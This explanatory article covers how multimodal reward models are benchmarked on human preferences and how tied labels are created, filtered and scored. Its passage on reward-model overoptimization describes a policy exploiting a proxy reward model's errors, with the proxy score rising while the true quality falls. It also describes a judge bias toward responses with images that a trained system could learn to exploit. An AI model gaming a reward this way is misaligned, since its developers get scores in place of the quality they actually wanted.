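# Evaluating reward models on multimodal human preferences, and what to do with ties

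## What reward models are and how they are tested on human preferences

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares the outputs of another AI system as a stand-in for human judgement. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and training a chatbot or an image generator takes far more of them than a team of people could provide. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to judge the remaining outputs. They usually test a reward model by giving it pairs of outputs that people have already compared and counting how often it picks the one people preferred.

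Counting how often a reward model agrees with people is easy when people always prefer one of the two outputs, but often they don't. Two images can fit a description equally well or equally badly, and an honest judge would then call it a tie. How testers treat ties changes the scores they publish.

### What reward models are used for

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in three steps. First, about 40 hired contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning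 algorithm adjusted the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. This last step used roughly 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the reward model's scores replaced human judgments of the answers.

A second use of reward models is best-of-N selection, which needs no further training of the generator. A system generates N responses to one prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. For example, an image service could produce sixteen images and show the user only the highest-scoring one. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) places this kind of selection at inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests.

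Both uses search for high scores, so both also find the places where the reward model is wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how bad this gets. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels and optimised against those. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score went on rising. For best-of-N selection the gold score followed

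$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}}$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d measures how far selection has moved the outputs away from the generator's ordinary ones. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. Past that point, generating more candidates makes the chosen one worse on average.

Because a model stood in for the humans in this experiment, the results show how a learned copy diverges from its target, and only by analogy how a reward model diverges from people's preferences. The fits in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) relate the peak gain in gold score to the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. That quantity grows by a factor of only about 1.4 between 600 comparisons and 300,000, so adding more labels helps slowly.

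Why not just train a system with the reward model and look at the result? Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, note that tests of the finished system evaluate the reward model only indirectly. If the system turns out badly, the fault could lie with the reward model, the training algorithm or the model they started from. If it turns out well, the reward model may still have errors that this particular training run never reached. A direct test takes the other ingredients out, and it costs a few thousand judgements instead of a training run. (Whether a good result on the direct test predicts a good system is a separate, empirical matter.)

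### How human choices become scores

A preference pair, the basic unit of the data, consists of one prompt, two responses, and a label marking either the response people preferred or a tie. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 such pairs.

To learn scores from pairs, researchers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly always they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into the probability that one response is preferred:

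$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the score. If the first response scores 2.3 and the second 1.3, the difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. Scores of 102.3 and 101.3 would give the same 73%. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 2.3 on its own doesn't show whether a response is good.

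Training minimises the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where y_w is the response people preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the same curve as above. With a score difference of 1 the loss is 0.31 if people did prefer the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they preferred the other. Lowering the average loss therefore means pulling the scores of preferred responses above those of rejected ones.

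The two probabilities in the formula add up to one, so a tie has nowhere to go. Equal scores give 50%, but that is a forecast that people will split evenly between the responses, which is different from a forecast that each of them will call the two equal. (Extensions of the formula add a separate probability for a tie.)

### Scalar reward models and generative judges

A scalar reward model gives each response a number, and its preference between two responses comes from comparing their numbers. Developers usually make one by taking a language model, or a multimodal model that also handles images or other media, and replacing the final layer, which produces words, with a small "reward head" that produces a number. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind for text, images and video.

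A generative judge is a language or multimodal model that writes its verdict, often after writing out its reasoning. Developers can prompt an ordinary chatbot to act as a judge, but they also train models specifically for judging. A generative judge usually reads both responses together, so their order can affect its verdict. Scalar reward models usually avoid this problem because they score each response separately.

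The trade-off is mostly between computation and transparency. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the scalar design as fast but a "black box", and the generative design as easier to interpret but much more computationally demanding. It also compares their accuracy, using a common dataset and training strategy. On VL-RewardBench, a test on questions about images, the scalar model scored 75.6% and a generative judge with long written reasoning scored 71.4%. On *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a similar test, the scalar model scored 64.5% and the judge 82.2%, with most of the gap coming from coding and from safety and bias. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more training data in those areas would help the scalar model catch up. The comparison doesn't show that either design is better in general.

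Multimodal tasks are also divided into understanding and generation, according to the type of response. In an understanding task, the response is text about an image, a video or a sound, such as an answer to "what is the man on the left holding?" In a generation task, the response is itself an image, a video, a sound clip or a 3D object. Image editing counts as generation because the response is an image, even though the prompt includes one too. For an understanding task, the reward model has to check written claims against the material in the prompt. For a generation task, it has to compare two responses on how well each fits the words of the prompt, and often also on how good each looks or sounds. Some newer systems produce text and images in one sequence, and a reward model for those has to do both.

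### One pair from prompt to score

In an invented text-to-image example, two image generators each produce a picture for the prompt "a cat asleep in the basket of a red bicycle, in front of a blue door". Image A matches the prompt. In image B, the cat is sitting on the pavement.

People label the pair first. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), three professional annotators each rate their preference on a seven-point scale without knowing which generator made which image, and the majority decides the label. Suppose all three favour A, so the label is A.

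Next the reward model receives the prompt and the images without the label. A scalar reward model might return 2.3 for A and 1.3 for B. The higher score makes A the verdict, which counts as correct because it matches the label. Scores of 1.31 and 1.30 would also count as correct, since the size of the gap doesn't matter. A generative judge receives both images with instructions to name the better one. Hu and colleagues run every pair twice, swapping the images the second time, and count both verdicts. A judge that always picks the image shown first is therefore right once and wrong once on every pair, which gives it an accuracy of 50%.

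The published score is the share of correct verdicts. The text-to-image part of that benchmark has 1,000 pairs, and each judge gives two verdicts per pair, for a total of 2,000. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 74.4%, or about 1,488 correct verdicts.

The model's 74.4% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from random guessing, but the human annotators agreed with one another on 95.3% of these pairs, so the model had plenty of room to improve. Agreement was that high partly because Hu and colleagues removed pairs on which the annotators were far apart or close to undecided. Without such filtering, agreement is much lower. The contractors of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on their choices predicted them with 72.4% accuracy (69.6% for contractors whose labels were not used in training). A score in the low seventies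 can therefore be close to the best available on one dataset but mediocre on another.

### The same pair with a human tie

If image B also showed the cat asleep in the basket, and the annotators preferred neither image, they could label the pair a tie. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), which introduced a public collection of more than half a million such image comparisons, includes this label for pairs in which neither image is significantly preferred. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used the recorded choices of the collection's 631 most active users to test whether a reward model can learn one person's taste.

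Whoever runs the test must first decide whether to keep tied pairs. Hu and colleagues remove pairs on which the majority vote is a tie, arguing that they reveal little about how well a judge agrees with people. This argument has some merit, since a tied pair has no winner for the model to identify. But a reward model in use will often score equally good responses, and if it scores one of them much higher, training will push the generator toward a difference that people don't care about. A test without ties can't detect that fault. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tied pairs and reports results both with and without them.

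If the pair stays in the test set, the model needs a way to answer "tie". A generative judge needs only one more line in its instructions. A scalar reward model almost never gives two responses exactly equal scores, so the tester has to pick a threshold and count any smaller difference as a tie. If the model scores A at 2.3 and B at 1.3, a threshold of 0.5 makes the verdict A, and a threshold of 1.5 makes it a tie. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the right threshold, so the same scores can be correct or incorrect on this pair depending on the threshold the tester chooses afterwards.

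The tester also has to decide how to score ties. Suppose the model picks A and the humans said tie. A tester who treats "tie" as a third possible answer counts this as a full error, the same as picking a picture that people clearly liked less. Another tester might give half credit. If the model answers "tie" when people clearly preferred A, that could count as an error, half an error, or an abstention that is left out of the count. Adding a third answer also lowers the accuracy of random guessing from a half to a third. The same reward model can therefore have very different accuracy figures under different scoring rules.

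### The line of benchmarks

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first broad benchmark for reward models, in 2024. It covers only text, with sections on chat, safety and reasoning. Multimodal benchmarks followed within the year, with MJ-Bench and GenAI-Bench for generated images and VL-RewardBench for models that answer questions about images. In February 2025, Yasunaga and colleagues released Multimodal RewardBench, which has 5,211 pairs in six areas of image understanding. VideoGen-RewardBench covered generated video the same year. In October 2025, Jin and colleagues released Omni-RewardBench, which has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks in text, image, video, audio and 3D. It was unusual in keeping human ties and in attaching a written criterion to each comparison. Multimodal RewardBench 2, released by Hu and colleagues in December 2025, covers text-to-image generation, image editing,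 responses that mix text with images, and reasoning about images. In May 2026, *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* added a benchmark for text responses about video.

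## How preference pairs and tie labels are made

To make a benchmark, researchers choose prompts, collect responses, ask people which response is better, reduce their answers to one label per pair, and discard the pairs they don't trust. Any of these steps can remove ties, sometimes before anyone has looked at the pair.

### Choosing prompts and responses

Most prompts come from older benchmarks. Hu and colleagues drew theirs from 21 tasks and used only the test portions of existing benchmarks so that the prompts wouldn't overlap with training data. They wrote new prompts for uses the older benchmarks didn't cover, such as combining several photos into one picture or adding a poster's worth of text to an image.

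The choice of responses has more effect on ties. Two pictures from the same generator usually differ less than pictures from different generators, and small differences are hard to judge. In 57.4% of the pairs in Hu and colleagues' benchmark, both responses come from the same model. On the three tasks that involve generating images, the best judges agreed with people roughly 5 to 13 percentage points less often on those pairs than on pairs from different models. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 182,000 comparisons of generated videos as training data, always pairing videos from different generators.

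Jin and colleagues used less uniform material, with images from 27 generators but audio clips from only one, and 3D objects also from only one. If people judge more audio pairs than image pairs to be ties, the reason may be that the clips share a generator, rather than anything about sound.

For each question about college subjects or mathematics, Yasunaga and colleagues generated ten responses with one model, then paired one that reached the right final answer with one that didn't. They took both responses from the same model so that the pair would differ in correctness more than in style. They discarded the 20% of prompts on which all ten responses were right or all ten were wrong. Any two responses to such a prompt would have tied on correctness, so discarding these prompts removed those ties before annotators saw them.

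Other pairs in the same benchmark were labeled without annotators. For short questions about images, the chosen response is the known answer and the rejected one is a wrong option. For tests of bias, a prompt might show a photo of someone and ask whether they are rich or poor, and the chosen response is always "unclear". For typesetting code, a program renders the model's code as an image and compares it with the original, and a response with a similarity below 0.7 becomes the rejected one. Adding up the categories, 2,790 of the 5,211 pairs were labeled in ways like these. Experts judged the other 2,421, so only a little under half of the benchmark is "expert-annotated". The labels made without annotators are mostly reliable, but none of them can be a tie.

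### Filtering for difficulty

If every reward model gets a pair right, the pair can't help rank them. Two of the benchmarks therefore use other AI models to find hard pairs, one at the start of the process and the other at the end.

Hu and colleagues filter the pairs before people label them. They have nine multimodal models judge each pair in both orders, and they drop the pair if at least 90% of the 18 verdicts (17 or more) agree. Because there are no human labels yet, the filter measures only whether the models agree with each other, so it removes any pairs that all nine models get wrong as well as those they all get right.

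*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) took pairs that already had labels from five public datasets. The labels came from GPT-4V, visitors to an online demo, paid annotators, and deliberately inserting errors into good descriptions. Four small vision-language models each judged every pair three times in random order, and the majority vote became that model's judgment. The researchers kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong. They used small models because pairs chosen to defeat the strongest current model would soon be out of date and might reflect a quirk of that one model.

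A filter like this also collects labelling errors, because a model that judges a mislabelled pair correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs have the wrong label. If all four models misjudge the same 5% of the correctly labelled pairs, about 48 hard pairs enter the set. If all four correctly judge the same 60% of the mislabelled pairs, another 30 enter. Wrong labels then make up 38% of the filtered set, compared with 5% of the original pairs.

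Human checking was therefore essential, and it cut the set from 3,785 pairs to 932. Five of the paper's authors discarded pairs whose preferred response was actually worse, pairs in which both responses were wrong, and pairs of correct responses that differed only in style. They also dropped pairs with blurry images or questions beyond graduate-level knowledge. At about 65 seconds per pair, one pass through the original set would take about 68 hours.

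### Deciding what to ask

Annotators can give an overall preference, or they can compare the responses on one stated quality. The two questions produce different ties.

Hu and colleagues have annotators rate each image from 0 to 3 on how well it follows the instructions, its visual quality, and the accuracy of any lettering, and write a short reason. For edited images, annotators also rate how well the result respects the original. They then weigh all this to give a single overall preference.

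Liu and colleagues have annotators judge each pair of videos separately on visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matches the prompt, without weighing these against each other. The annotators record "A wins", "ties" or "B wins" for each criterion, so a pair can be a tie on motion but a win for A on visual quality.

Jin and colleagues attach a written criterion to every comparison. Annotators write several criteria for a prompt, and three annotators then label the responses under each criterion as better, worse or tied. For the cat asleep in a bicycle basket, one criterion might be that the door is blue and another that the cat's pose looks natural. If both images have a blue door, they tie on the first criterion, even if one of the cats has five legs. Ties arise naturally because the annotators base the criteria on the prompt, and the two responses may not differ on a given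 criterion. These ties are usually easy to interpret.

The wording of the instructions also affects how often annotators agree. In pilot rounds, Yasunaga and colleagues found annotators marking responses down over details that couldn't be determined from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After they rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, the share of responses on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. However, two responses that differ only in minor faults now both count as correct, so the label no longer records the difference.

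### Turning several answers into one label

For general questions about images, Yasunaga and colleagues ask three annotators whether each response is correct and which one is better. Annotators can answer "about equal", although a reward model tested on the benchmark must choose a winner. The researchers use the majority answer, and drop the pair if the majority says "about equal" or all three annotators disagree. For the knowledge and mathematics questions, annotators check only whether the reasoning is also correct in the response with the right final answer. This check removed 40% of the samples because their reasoning was flawed.

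Hu and colleagues describe their scale as having seven points, but their appendix lists six answers: A is significantly better, A is marginally better, "Unsure or A is negligibly better", and the same three for B. They count ratings of 1 or 2 as votes for B, 3 or 4 as ties, and 5 or more as votes for A. This is symmetrical if the six answers are numbered 1 to 6, so the examples below assume that they are.

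Three rules then remove pairs. A pair goes if its highest and lowest ratings are more than 4 points apart, if its average rating lies between 3.0 and 4.0, or if most of the votes are ties. These invented ratings show how the rules combine:

| Three ratings | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4 | A, A, tie | Kept, label A |
| 6, 5, 2 | A, A, B | Kept, label A |
| 6, 4, 4 | A, tie, tie | Dropped: most votes are ties |
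| 6, 6, 1 | A, A, B | Dropped: ratings 5 points apart |
| 5, 5, 1 | A, A, B | Dropped: average of 3.67 |

Hu and colleagues explain that the rule about averages is meant to remove pairs on which annotators were uncertain. It also removes some pairs on which they disagreed, because disagreement can produce an average near the middle. The rule removes the pair in the last row, for example, although no annotator was uncertain. Two thought A was a little better and one thought B was much better.

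For the three tasks that involve generating images, annotators judged 5,900 pairs, and 3,000 remained after filtering. For the fourth task, reasoning about images, three annotators check the reasoning in each response separately, and the researchers build pairs from the results. The preferred response has a correct answer and reasoning that all three annotators accept. The other has either a wrong answer (676 pairs) or a correct answer with reasoning that all three reject (324 pairs). As with the built-in labels of Yasunaga and colleagues, this method cannot produce a tie.

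Li and colleagues had 1,204 pairs of responses to label, all to hard questions in mathematics and other subjects. They first matched the responses for length to within 10%, so that the labels could not simply favour the longer one. GPT-4o then drafted a label and a written justification for each pair, and the researchers reviewed the drafts. They discarded pairs in which both answers were wrong, preferred the correct answer when only one was correct, and preferred the more complete and logical reasoning when both were correct. This left 318 pairs, which together with the earlier 932 make up the benchmark's 1,250.

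A draft label saves time but can sway the person checking it. GPT-4o had also written some of the responses and was later one of the judges tested. The risk of bias is small when exactly one answer is correct, since reviewers could consult the official solution, but greater when both are correct and the label depends on which response's reasoning reads better.

Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of their instances because the criterion was invalid, and then 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. Together, these cuts removed 38% of the original collection if both percentages refer to it, or about 35% if the second refers to what was left after the first cut. They kept pairs that the annotators called ties.

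| Pipeline | Pairs | Source of the label | Treatment of human ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yasunaga and colleagues | 5,211 | Experts for 2,421 pairs, known answers or built-in labels for the rest | Allowed as an answer for general questions, then dropped |
| Li and colleagues | 1,250 | Existing labels or GPT-4o drafts, checked by the researchers | No tie label; reviewers discard pairs that differ only in style |
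| Hu and colleagues | 4,000 | Three annotators per pair, or per response for reasoning | Allowed for generated images, then dropped |
| Jin and colleagues | 3,725 | Three annotators, under a written criterion | Kept |
| Liu and colleagues (training data) | 182,000 | Professional annotators, on three qualities | Kept, separately for each quality |

Liu and colleagues also built a test set, VideoGen-RewardBench, with 26,500 labelled pairs of videos. They report accuracy on it and on the older GenAI-Bench, both with and without ties. The version without ties includes only pairs labelled "A wins" or "B wins".

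### What a tie can mean

Annotators can call a pair a tie for several different reasons, and a single tie label doesn't record which one applied. In the simplest case, both images for the prompt about the cat in the bicycle basket show everything requested and look equally good. A reward model should give them similarly high scores.

One image may also be slightly better in a way that the annotator doesn't notice, such as having a little more detail in the fur. Whether the annotator reports a tie then depends on how closely they look and what they are asked. Liu and colleagues had annotators score each video from 1 to 5 and also compare videos in pairs. The annotators could often see a difference between videos they had given the same score, so the coarse scale made visibly different videos appear tied. The middle answers used by Hu and colleagues similarly combine the annotator's uncertainty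 ("unsure") with a very small difference between the images ("negligibly better").

Strengths can also offset each other. Image A might have the right door but a badly drawn bicycle, while image B has a perfect bicycle but a green door. An annotator who cares equally about accuracy and visual quality would call this a tie, although the images are easy to tell apart. Separate labels would record a clear preference for A on accuracy and for B on visual quality. A reward model that prefers A has weighted the two faults differently from the annotator, rather than missed anything in the images. A developer who cares more about following the prompt might want that preference.

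Two failures can also tie. If both images wrongly show a dog on a skateboard, both deserve low scores. Their scores should be nearly equal, as they should for two excellent images, so the tie label alone isn't enough to identify a reward model that scores both dogs highly. An annotation form could record the difference by offering "both good" and "both bad" as separate answers. Yasunaga and colleagues collect the same information by asking annotators whether each response is correct before they compare the two. Their reviewers then drop the ties, so the benchmark doesn't use this information for tied pairs.

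Finally, combining annotators' answers can produce a tie even when most of them had a preference. If one person prefers A, another prefers B and a third is undecided, there is no majority, and a researcher might record a tie. That would be misleading if the three have different tastes. People who like photographs and people who like cartoons may each have a strong preference between two pictures, and a system that serves both groups should learn that their preferences differ. Jin and colleagues reduce this problem by removing conflicting preferences before they count ties, so a tie in their data is more likely to mean that people agreed the responses were equal under the criterion.

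### Measuring agreement between annotators

The obvious way to check labels is to count how often two annotators give the same one. But people who guess will also agree some of the time, and how often depends on the number of possible labels. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Li and colleagues measured kappa on a sample of 100 pairs. It averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 depending on which two annotators they compared. If A and B are the only labels and are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.70 corresponds to 85% raw agreement. If "tie" were a third label, as common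 as the others, chance agreement would be a third, and the same kappa would correspond to 80% raw agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators and allows for missing answers:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the disagreement observed among the annotators, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. The researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. This is useful when ties are allowed, because one annotator choosing A and another choosing B can count as a bigger disagreement than one choosing A and another choosing a tie. Basic kappa counts both disagreements equally.

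Papers also report unanimity, which gives lower figures than agreement between two people. Yasunaga and colleagues report that all three annotators agreed on correctness 75% of the time, so the other 25% of cases must be two-to-one splits. In each split, one of the three possible pairs of annotators agrees, so two annotators picked at random would agree 75% + 25%/3, or about 83%, of the time. Before the new instructions, the equivalent figure was 74%, close to the 73% that Ouyang and colleagues found among their contractors.

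### How filtering raises human agreement

Hu and colleagues report 95.6% agreement between annotators across their three image-generation tasks. This figure excludes ties and covers only the pairs kept after filtering, roughly half of the total, so it is higher than agreement on the full set would be.

Suppose, for example, that half of all pairs have a clearly better response, which each annotator independently picks 97% of the time. In the other half, the responses are so close that annotators choose at random. Two annotators will agree on 94% of the clear pairs and 50% of the close ones, or 72% overall. Removing the close pairs raises agreement from 72% to 94%, although the annotators judge no better than before.

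Researchers don't know which pairs are clear, so they have to infer it from the annotators' answers. Measuring agreement on those same answers adds a further bias. Suppose three annotators chose between A and B by tossing coins. They would be unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs, and a researcher who kept only those would report 100% agreement on random labels. Hu and colleagues' annotators weren't answering at random, and the rules don't require unanimity, but the selection still biases measured agreement upwards. The company that supplied the annotators also flagged disagreements, and its reviewers corrected judgements where they thought it necessary, so the 95.6% doesn't measure agreement among people working entirely independently. Asking new annotators to label the surviving pairs would give a less biased estimate.

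Filtering for difficulty, by contrast, lowers the models' scores. The clearest case is Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four small models that Li and colleagues used to find hard pairs. It scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs, which all passed this filter, and 51.1% on the reasoning pairs, which didn't go through it. Random guessing would score 50% on both. The much larger Qwen2-VL-72B, which wasn't used in the filtering, still scored only 32.8% on the hallucination pairs. Li and colleagues take results like this as evidence that the small models' failures reflect limits common to vision-language models in general. But models from the same family may also share particular faults, so a result from an unrelated model is better evidence.

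Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter could introduce bias, but argue that using nine varied models and a 90% threshold ensures that it removes only nearly trivial pairs. That makes a large distortion of the ranking less likely, but the filtering still affects the gap between people and models, because the pipeline removes both pairs on which people disagree and pairs on which models agree. The gap of about 21 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the annotators on text-to-image pairs would probably be smaller on a random sample, where people would disagree more often and more of the pairs would be easy for the model.

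There is a good reason to filter anyway: with clear labels, an error can be attributed to the model. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the model's own mistakes. A model that picks the truly better response with probability a will then match the label with probability

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

Models that are really 90% and 80% accurate score 86% and 77% when 5% of the labels are wrong, and 70% and 65% when 25% are wrong. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the difference between any two models' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so a researcher with noisy labels needs many more pairs to be sure of the ranking. This is a strong argument for removing doubtful labels when a question has a known answer, such as how many directions a car may take at a traffic light.

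The argument is weaker for matters of taste. If half of all people prefer one picture and half prefer the other, neither label is an error that better annotation could fix, and a reward model ought to predict the even split. Stricter filters discard both the pairs that people judge to be equal and the pairs on which they hold opposite preferences. Jin and colleagues keep agreed ties, which restores only the first kind. Testing a reward model on the second kind would require publishing each annotator's answer alongside the final label.

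## How tests are divided by input and output type

Testers sort a benchmark's labelled pairs into splits and report a score for each, because a single overall score can hide differences between splits. HPSv2, a small model trained to score generated images, averages 62.1% accuracy across seven tasks in Jin and colleagues' benchmark, once human ties are removed. It has the highest score of any model they tested on text-to-image pairs, 73.7%, but does no better than guessing on pairs of written answers, at 49.2%.

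Testers can divide response pairs by modality (the kinds of material in the prompt and response), by the skill needed to judge them well, or by the criterion people used to compare them.

### Dividing by modality

Jin and colleagues divide their benchmark this way, into four understanding tasks and five generation tasks.

| Task | Items | Human ties | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text prompts | 417 | 12% | 15 |
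| Questions about images | 528 | 19% | 19 |
| Questions about videos | 443 | 14% | 4 |
| Questions about audio | 357 | 6% | 2 |
| Text to image | 509 | 13% | 27 |
| Text to video | 529 | 12% | 8 |
| Text to audio | 411 | 4% | 1 |
| Text to 3D | 302 | 13% | 1 |
| Image editing | 229 | 10% | 10 |

The share of ties in each task can be calculated from the published accuracies. With ties removed, every text-to-audio score is a whole number of correct verdicts divided by 396, so 15 of the 411 items must be ties. The same calculation for the other tasks brings the total to 441 ties, or 12% of the benchmark.

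An item is one pair of responses judged on one criterion, so a pair with several criteria counts as several items. Text-to-image pairs have 7.6 criteria on average, so the 509 items probably come from fewer than 70 pairs of images. A reward model that misreads one of those images can get seven or eight items wrong at once, which makes the split a noisier measure than 509 independent items would be.

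A task's name can also be misleading. Jin and colleagues present each 3D object as a set of pictures from several angles, because the models they test can't take 3D files as input. The 3D split therefore tests how well a model judges pictures of objects, but it can't test whether the model would notice a fault that shows only when someone turns the object around or tries to print it.

### Dividing by skill

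Every pair in Yasunaga and colleagues' Multimodal RewardBench consists of two text responses to a prompt about an image. The pairs are divided into six domains: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning (mathematics and coding), safety (bias and toxicity), and short questions about images. Because the input and output types are the same throughout, they can't explain a difference in scores between two domains, which makes that difference easier to interpret than one between, say, images and audio.

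Two models with the same overall score can have different skills. In Jin and colleagues' results for this benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both score 72.0% overall. Gemini does better on the bias pairs, with 94.5% to Claude's 76.8%. Claude does better on coding, with 65.1% to Gemini's 55.5%, so a developer training a coding assistant would want Claude.

Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model from Meta, scores 20.9% on the bias pairs. A model that couldn't tell the responses apart would score about 50%, so Llama can distinguish them but usually prefers the wrong one, which on these pairs is a guess about someone's wealth or job instead of the answer "unclear". A model could also score very high on these pairs just by preferring cautious answers. Gemini's 94.5% may reflect sensitivity to stereotypes or only a general preference for caution, and this split alone can't show which.

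*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides skills into 21 categories, from counting objects to geometry. Three large vision-language models tagged each of 321,000 preference pairs with its three most relevant categories. Locating objects accounts for 16.7% of the tags and code for 0.1%, so a random sample of 1,000 pairs would include only about three that involve code. To test rare skills, benchmark designers need to sample them deliberately, but then the overall score no longer reflects how often users need each skill.

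### Results on four tasks with images

Hu and colleagues mix the two approaches in Multimodal RewardBench 2. The type of output defines the three tasks that involve generating images (responses that mix text with images are called "interleaved"), while a skill, reasoning about images, defines the fourth. In their paper, updated in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on every task. These are the percentages of correct verdicts for five of the fifteen judges they prompted:

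| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |

The models date from 2025, so the figures are better for showing how scores differ between splits than for choosing a judge today. Reasoning is Gemini 3 Pro's best task but the other four models' worst. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning is hard to judge because a problem can have several valid solutions and a judge must assess the answer and the explanation together.

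Some responses in the reasoning task contain only text, and others include images that the system drew or edited while working. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by which responses had images, and the results show that GPT-4.1 was not guessing, although its 53.0% on the task is close to chance. The next table gives these results for pairs in which one response has the right answer and the other a wrong one.

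| Judge | Both text only | Both with images | Only the better response has images | Only the worse response has images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 84.8 | 87.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5 | 80.3 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 | 66.2 | 79.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.6 | 50.4 | 81.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.9 | 54.4 | 80.0 | 33.2 |

A judge that always picked the response with images, regardless of the answers, would score 100% in the third column and 0% in the last. GPT-4.1 comes close to doing this. The benchmark has about as many mixed pairs of one kind as of the other, so GPT-4.1's high score on one kind and low score on the other average out to a total near 50%.

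Stronger judges also favour responses with pictures. GPT-5 is right on 80% of pairs when both responses are plain text, but on only 40% when the wrong answer comes with a picture. Even Gemini 3 Pro loses 15 points between the last two columns, and 18 on pairs where both answers are right but one has faulty reasoning. If a developer used any of these judges to train a system that can choose whether to draw, the system would probably learn to draw more often, whether or not the drawings helped.

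Images may not fully explain the result, because some of the responses with images came from specialised agents that can run code and call image tools, and those agents may also write differently. Hu and colleagues could test this by deleting the images from the same responses and having them judged again.

### Failures of perception, dominance and fusion

Chan and colleagues' 2026 benchmark for text, audio and vision is also called Omni-RewardBench, but it is separate from the one by Jin and colleagues. Chan and colleagues name three kinds of failure in judging mixed material: failures of perception, dominance of one modality, and failures to combine information across modalities. Any of these could produce the same wrong verdict.

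In an invented example, a prompt shows a video of a quiet street and asks what happens. A dog barks out of view, and then a man in the picture turns round. Response A is "The man turns because of a dog", and response B is "The man turns for no clear reason". A reward model that prefers B may have failed to detect the bark, which is a failure of perception. It may have detected the bark but judged from the picture alone, so that vision dominates. Or it may have used both the bark and the turn without connecting them, which is a failure of fusion.

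A tester could tell these failures apart with extra runs on the same pair. Asking the model to list the sounds checks perception. If it lists the bark, the tester can remove the soundtrack and see whether the verdict changes. If the verdict stays at B, that suggests the sound doesn't affect it. To check fusion, the tester could state the connection in words ("the man turns because he hears the bark") and see whether the verdict changes to A. None of these checks is conclusive, since a model may describe a sound when asked and still fail to use it when judging, but each narrows down what a developer would need to fix.

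The preference for images that Hu and colleagues found resembles the dominance of one modality in the street example. However, the judges in their study favour images in the responses and seem to treat the presence of an image as a merit, while the judge in the street example treats one modality in the prompt as the only evidence.

### Why a low audio score need not mean weak hearing

On text-to-audio pairs, the six models that Jin and colleagues tested without modification averaged 52.6% with ties removed, hardly better than guessing. Jin and colleagues describe the low scores on audio, 3D and image editing as an imbalance between modalities, since developers have concentrated on text and images. That may be right, but the audio split differs from the others in several ways besides sound, so the low score doesn't necessarily show that the models process audio poorly.

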